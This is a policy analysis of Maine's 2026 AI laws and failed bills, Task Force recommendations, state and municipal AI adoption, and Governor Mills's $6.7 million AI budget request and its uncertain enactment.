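Other states have since passed laws. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed one that bans companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18 (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). California's new law instead requires developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Maine's next Legislature will be able to compare both approaches with the ban on access in LD 2162.

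The privacy bill, LD 1822, would have strictly limited the personal data that companies could collect, store and sell, such as locations, browsing histories and biometric information. One of the main arguments for it was that companies can use such data to train AI. Businesses objected that the bill would restrict their advertising and be hard to comply with. Central Maine (2026) reported that the House and Senate each passed a version but never agreed on one. The bill's failure also matters for AI regulation, because the Task Force saw a privacy law as a foundation for later AI laws.

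Committees had also rejected bills on AI in medical and dental insurance claims, in setting rents and in "dynamic pricing", where a business uses AI to offer customers different prices for the same thing. Recording Law describes one of the insurance bills, LD 955, as in force since January 2026, but the same page lists it as pending. Central Maine's report that the insurance proposals died is more reliable. The pricing bill addressed an existing practice. Consumer Reports found that the grocery delivery company Instacart had charged some customers up to 23 percent more if it had flagged them as having higher incomes. Instacart reportedly stopped offering stores the option after the story came out.

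### Courts, public education and monitoring

Some harmful uses of AI are already illegal. The Maine Human Rights Act, for instance, bans discrimination in jobs, housing and credit, whether or not it involves AI. The Task Force wanted courts to have guidance on applying such statutes to AI. For example, an employer whose hiring software screens out older applicants might argue that it never chose to discriminate and does not know how the software ranks people. The Legislature could settle the point before anyone sues by stating that using software is no defence.

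The effect of such a statement would depend on its form. Judges decide what a statute means and need not follow a later legislature's opinion of an earlier law, but an amendment binds them. LD 1944 changed the statute's definition, so no court has to decide whether an AI-made picture counts as an image.

The proposed AI literacy campaign is aimed at harms that laws cannot stop in time. The Task Force suggested working through banks, faith groups and legal services organisations as well as libraries and clinics, with material for older adults and young people in particular. Banks are a sensible choice because a customer about to send money to a scammer using a cloned voice may speak to a teller first.

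Learning to spot AI is the part of AI literacy that becomes outdated fastest, because fakes keep getting more convincing. A habit of checking stays useful longer, since someone who hangs up and calls their grandson on his usual number does not need to judge whether the voice was real. Mills requested money for the campaign in her supplemental budget.

The Task Force wanted state agencies to report new risks in the fields they regulate, and a central office to coordinate the agencies. For example, a voice-cloning scam might reach the Attorney General as a consumer complaint, the health department as a case of elder abuse, and a financial regulator as a bank's loss. Each agency might see too few cases to recognise a pattern. The central office could also follow federal law and court decisions and share information with other states.

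### Narrow laws or a broad framework

Kuhn said the Democrats were taking "almost a whack-a-mole type of approach", with each bill addressing one specific harm. She thought a broad framework was premature for Maine and wanted to see other states try one first. Narrow bills let legislators agree on one harm without agreeing about AI in general, as the unanimous vote on LD 524 showed, and businesses can see fairly easily which rules apply to them.

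Republicans worried about over-regulation. Representative Jennifer Poirier of Skowhegan, who sits on the Judiciary Committee with Kuhn, said her caucus was focused on protecting children but doubted that regulation would ever keep up with AI. "You can't always legislate your way out of everything," she said, arguing that adults should use common sense. That argument is fair for a clumsy political deepfake but weaker when software decides an insurance claim or sets a rent, because a careful adult may have no way to know that AI was involved.

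Supporters of a broad framework can argue that waiting for each harm to appear leaves residents unprotected in the meantime. Police could not charge the man with the soccer photographs because no law yet covered his conduct. Supporters can also point out that Maine's new laws mostly deal with deception, sexual images and unlicensed therapy, while the bills on insurance, rents, prices and personal data all failed. A framework could set common duties for important decisions of this kind without a separate bill for each industry.

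Colorado passed the best-known example in 2024. As first enacted, it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI helps decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. In 2025 Colorado postponed the law's start to the end of June 2026, so there were no results yet when Kuhn spoke in early 2026. A Maine legislator who wants to borrow from the law should check the version now in force rather than the 2024 text. Colorado has since supplemented its framework with a narrow law on AI therapy, enacted in June 2026 and much like Maine's.

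In a Pan Atlantic Research poll of 810 Mainers, 66 percent were mostly concerned about AI's potential problems and 25 percent were mostly optimistic. The poll is much better evidence of public opinion than the Task Force's own small surveys, but it does not settle which kind of law to pass, because a worried person might want a broad framework, a few narrow laws or simply better enforcement. A campaign called Protect What's Human evidently thought some voters could still be persuaded. By early 2026 it had spent about $210,000 on ads for AI regulation, aimed at Republican voters around Bangor and Portland, and it planned to spend another $110,000.

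### Federal limits on state laws

Congress could make much of this debate moot by blocking state AI laws. In 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the provision was removed before the bill became law. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not itself cancel any state law, because the department would have to win its case.

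In June 2026, Congress was considering new proposals to restrict the states, which Phinney (2026) argued against in *AI is changing work. Maine must be free to respond*. Levy reported that by late October Congress was still doing little to regulate AI and states were passing laws despite Trump's warnings. Earlier that month, eight states had sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults.

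Maine's existing laws are probably less vulnerable to a federal challenge than a broad framework would be. Recording Law notes that they deal with consumer protection and crime, which states have traditionally controlled. States have also traditionally controlled the licensing of therapists. A law that told AI developers across the country how to design or test their models would be a more obvious target for the Justice Department.

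## Using AI in state agencies and towns, and paying for the plan

Six of the 33 recommendations in the October draft fall under the Task Force's third charge, to find promising uses of AI in government. But when Mills asked the Legislature for $6.7 million for AI in February 2026, just over half was for the State's own use and management of AI and for help to towns.

### From a pause to a policy

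In June 2023 MaineIT told state agencies to stop using generative AI for six months. ChatGPT had been public for less than seven months, and an employee could paste a resident's tax or medical details into a free website with no state contract limiting what the company did with them. MaineIT extended the pause by three months. In early 2024 it moved to principles and an acceptable-use policy. Such policies typically tell staff which tools they may use, what information they must keep out of them and when they must check the output.

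The pause probably did little harm, because hardly any agency work depended on generative AI yet. It would have been hard to maintain for long, because software companies were adding generative AI to the email, search and office programs that agencies already had, and the ban would gradually have extended to ordinary software.

Mills (2024) wrote in the December 2024 order creating the Task Force that MaineIT had taken steps to analyse the risks and had begun to "develop capabilities to support state agency usage of AI tools". But rules for individual employees do not settle which tools an agency should adopt, who tests them or how the public finds out about them. The public-sector recommendations mostly deal with those questions.

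### What an administration would have to do

The Maine AI Task Force (2025) wanted each cabinet agency to write a plan for AI, and a council drawn from the agencies to coordinate the work. The council would need the plans to see where agencies' work overlaps. If the labour and health departments both plan to use AI to translate letters to residents, for example, the council can have them test and buy one tool together. Staff would then need training, since an employee who does not know how a tool fails cannot check its output.

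The Task Force also proposed a public register of the AI tools the State uses. The register would be useful only if its entries were more specific than a label such as "AI-assisted case management". If the health department used software to sort benefit applications by urgency, for example, a good entry would name the software, its supplier and the official responsible for it. It would explain what the software does to an application, what personal data it uses and whether an employee reviews the result. It would also give the date and results of the latest test for errors and bias, and explain how applicants can challenge a decision.

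The State would need a rule for what to leave out, because important tools would be hard to find in a register that listed every spelling checker. One workable rule is to list any tool that influences a decision about a person or communicates with the public. Security software might need a shorter entry to avoid helping attackers.

Another aim was to speed up procurement, since a technology contract can take the State more than a year. An agency ordinarily writes a detailed specification, invites bids, scores them and negotiates terms. The delay does more harm when the State is buying AI than when it is buying trucks, because AI companies replace their models every few months. An agency that writes its specification in January may sign a contract the following spring for a tool that the supplier has already replaced. While they wait, employees may also be tempted to use free tools on their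 own accounts, where the State has no control over the data.

California's alternative is a request for ideas, in which an agency publishes a problem, such as long waits at a tax call centre, and companies propose solutions. The agency can then test the best proposals on a small scale before committing to a full contract, so staff do not have to guess in advance what the technology can do.

With this method, proposals for quite different products are hard to compare fairly, and the company that runs the trial has an advantage in competing for the main contract. Maine could limit both problems by announcing beforehand how it would judge a trial, for instance by the share of callers who got a correct answer. Whatever the method, the State should ask for the facts it needs for the register before it signs a contract, because a supplier has a reason to disclose its test results while it wants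 the business and may refuse afterward.

Towns have less capacity than state agencies to evaluate software, negotiate over data and train staff, and a town office with two or three employees cannot do all three. The Task Force therefore recommended help for towns and an innovation hub at the University of Maine, whose staff and students would work with public bodies on AI projects. A hub could evaluate a tool once for fifty towns. It would also need permanent staff to maintain what it builds, because students leave when they graduate.

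### Three uses and the checks they need

The Mills administration's budget request for towns prioritized using AI to speed up housing permits and improve cybersecurity. Another use is translation, as in the Task Force's New Jersey example.

For housing permits, software could compare an application with the town's rules and flag missing documents, so a builder learns of a gap in minutes instead of weeks. Each town has its own ordinance and sometimes amends it, so somebody has to confirm that the software is using the current text. The code officer should still make the decision. The officer should also fully review a random sample of applications, including some that the software passed, because reviewing only flagged applications would not reveal problems in the ones it wrongly passed.

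Security software monitors a network for unusual activity and can cut off a machine that seems to be under attack. A town needs to test the software with staged attacks and decide in advance which systems, most obviously emergency dispatch, the software may never shut down without a person's approval.

A family can lose its income if a translated benefits letter gives the wrong deadline. Agencies could use the software to translate general information, such as newsletters, where mistakes do less harm, and have a fluent speaker approve any letter that affects someone's rights. They would need to do much of this review only once, since they send the same standard letters thousands of times.

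### The $6.7 million request

Mills put her AI proposals in LD 2212, the supplemental budget, which changed the State's two-year budget partway through. In *Testimony in Favor of L.D. 2212*, GOPIF's director, Curran (2026), described 14 initiatives across eight agencies as "first steps". All but one, a grant programme at the Department of Labor, cite the Task Force's recommendations in their text. Most of the year's AI bills have no such explicit link to its work.

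The table combines the State Library's four lines. The amounts and votes come from the Maine Legislature's *LD 2212 Supplemental Budget* (2026), a tracking document dated 18 March. All the money was for the budget year from July 2026 to June 2027. The votes were cast by the policy committees, which advise the Appropriations Committee on the parts of the budget in their fields.

| Agency | Purpose | Amount | Duration | Policy committee's advice |
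|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Library | AI literacy campaign and grants to libraries | $2,250,000 | One-time | Include with changes, 6–5 |
| MaineIT | Data governance | $1,008,000 | One-time | Include, 7–6 |
| MaineIT | Training for state employees | $1,000,000 | One-time | Include, 11–2 |
| Department of Education | Guidance and training for educators | $500,000 | One-time | Include with changes, 6–4 |
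| University of Maine System | Public innovation hub | $400,000 | Ongoing | Include with changes, 10–1 |
| Maine Office of Community Affairs | Grants and advice for towns | $350,000 | Ongoing | Include, 6–3 |
| Department of Labor | Grants for AI training courses | $300,000 | One-time | Leave out, 5–3 |
| GOPIF | AI technology and coordination between agencies | $300,000 | One-time | Include, 7–6 |
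| GOPIF | Outside advice on procurement | $250,000 | One-time | Include, 7–6 |
| Department of Economic and Community Development | Training and consultants for small firms | $200,000 | Not stated | Include, 5–2 |
| GOPIF | A coordinator for AI policy | $167,800 | New post | Include, 7–6 |
| **Total** | | **$6,725,800** | | |

Curran's chart gives $250,000 for coordination and $300,000 for procurement advice, the reverse of the legislative figures. The total is the same either way.

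The State Library accounts for about a third of the request and MaineIT for about 30 percent. Staff training had broad support in committee, but the work of coordinating the plan had some of the weakest. Data governance (the rules and roles that decide how an organisation collects, stores, shares and protects data) and all three of GOPIF's lines each got through by a single vote.

About five-sixths of the money was for one year only. One-year funding works for designing a training course or studying procurement, but less well for data governance, because agencies collect new data every day and somebody has to keep the records in order after the consultants leave.

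The $350,000 for towns would come to roughly $700 for each of Maine's nearly 500 municipalities, so the programme could work only by choosing a few towns or by paying for advice and tools that many could share. Tanya Emery of the Maine Municipal Association told legislators on 19 February that its 70-member policy committee was neither for nor against the programme. The $1 million for training would come to less than $100 for each of the executive branch's well over 10,000 employees, enough for a short online course for everyone or for better teaching for those who handle sensitive cases.

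### Protection or capacity

Two supporters of the request classified the same money differently. Curran's chart puts MaineIT's training and data governance under public sector capacity and modernisation. The Task Force's co-chair, Daigler (2026), in *Statement in support of the Governor's initiatives on artificial intelligence*, listed them under AI's risks, alongside the grants for towns. By Daigler's classification, $2.36 million, or 35 percent of the request, is for protection from risk. Curran's chart has no heading for protection, though it lists the literacy campaign separately.

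Daigler had a point, since teaching a caseworker to keep medical records out of a chatbot protects people's privacy, and good data governance makes a leak less likely. But these lines protect residents only from the State's own mistakes. They would not help a woman targeted by a scammer who has cloned her grandson's voice, or a tenant whose landlord uses software to set the rent.

The literacy campaign was the only item in the request aimed directly at harms from outside government, and it relied on residents to protect themselves. The request included no money for investigators or lawyers to enforce Maine's new AI laws. It also included none specifically for the central monitoring of risks that the Task Force had recommended, although GOPIF's coordinator might have taken on part of that work.

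### What the signed budget establishes

On 18 March the Appropriations Committee had not voted on any of the 14 lines. It had finished the budget by about the end of the month, according to the Maine Municipal Association's *The End Is Near*. The Senate enacted LD 2212 by 18 votes to 16 on 9 April, as its *Roll Call #927* (2026) records. Mills signed it the next day, according to Stateside's *2026 Maine Legislative Session Wrap Up* (2026), and it became Public Law 2025, chapter 650.

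The official summaries do not show which AI budget lines survived. The Maine Legislature's summary of chapter 650 describes more than 80 lettered parts without mentioning AI. The law could still include AI funding, because the summary gives only one sentence to Part A, which contains all the appropriations.

The summary gives some reason to doubt that the Legislature adopted the changes the education policy committee wanted. The committee had advised putting the university's money into a new "Public AI Innovation Fund" and requiring reports from the university and the State Library. Several parts of the law create funds or require reports on other subjects, but none does so for AI. The Legislature may have dropped the proposed funding, or it may have approved it without the committee's conditions.

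The Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Signs Historic Supplemental Budget* does not include AI in its list of what the budget contains. Size alone does not explain the omission. The AI request was only about 2 percent of the $307 million in General Fund appropriations for 2026–27 in the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note*, but the Governor's list includes a smaller item, $267,000 a year for tracking sexual assault evidence kits. The final amount can also differ greatly from the request. Mills had asked for $700,000 to help schools ban mobile phones during the day, and the signed budget had $350,000.

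The $6.7 million is therefore safe to cite only as a request. An official who needs the enacted amounts would need to check Part A of chapter 650 programme by programme, starting with Information Services, for MaineIT's two lines. They would also need to check chapter 752, a later law that corrected errors in the budget and changed some appropriations.

Any AI money that passed probably arrived late. The Senate vote for the budget was well short of the two-thirds needed for an emergency law, so the budget could not take effect when signed. News From The States reported that most of the session's ordinary laws were due to take effect on 29 July, which was four weeks into the budget year. One-time programmes would have had about eleven months to hire people, award grants and spend the money. MaineIT would have had more time, because chapter 650 lets its Information Services programme carry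 unspent money forward each year.

### What passes to the next governor

The budget documents do not show whether the State had a coordinator, a training programme, a university hub or town grants in place by December 2026. A named coordinator, a count of employees trained or a list of towns that received grants would be better evidence.

Neither the register nor the agency plans had its own line in the request. Both would take staff time, but a governor could order cabinet agencies to write plans and list their AI tools without waiting for an appropriation, just as Mills created her data centre council. They are therefore a good test of an administration's interest in the Task Force's advice, since a shortage of money would be a poor excuse for not starting.

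Mills's successor, elected in November 2026, takes office on 6 January 2027 and has until early February to send the Legislature a budget for the two years from July 2027. The one-time appropriations in the 2026 request covered only the year to June 2027, so even if all of them passed, the new governor would have to ask for more money to continue the training, the data work or the literacy campaign.

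The coordinator's post would be the most vulnerable to the change of administration because it belongs to GOPIF, which Mills created in 2019 and which works on each governor's priorities. Training at MaineIT and a hub at the university would be based in institutions that outlast a governor, but they would still need funding from the Legislature.
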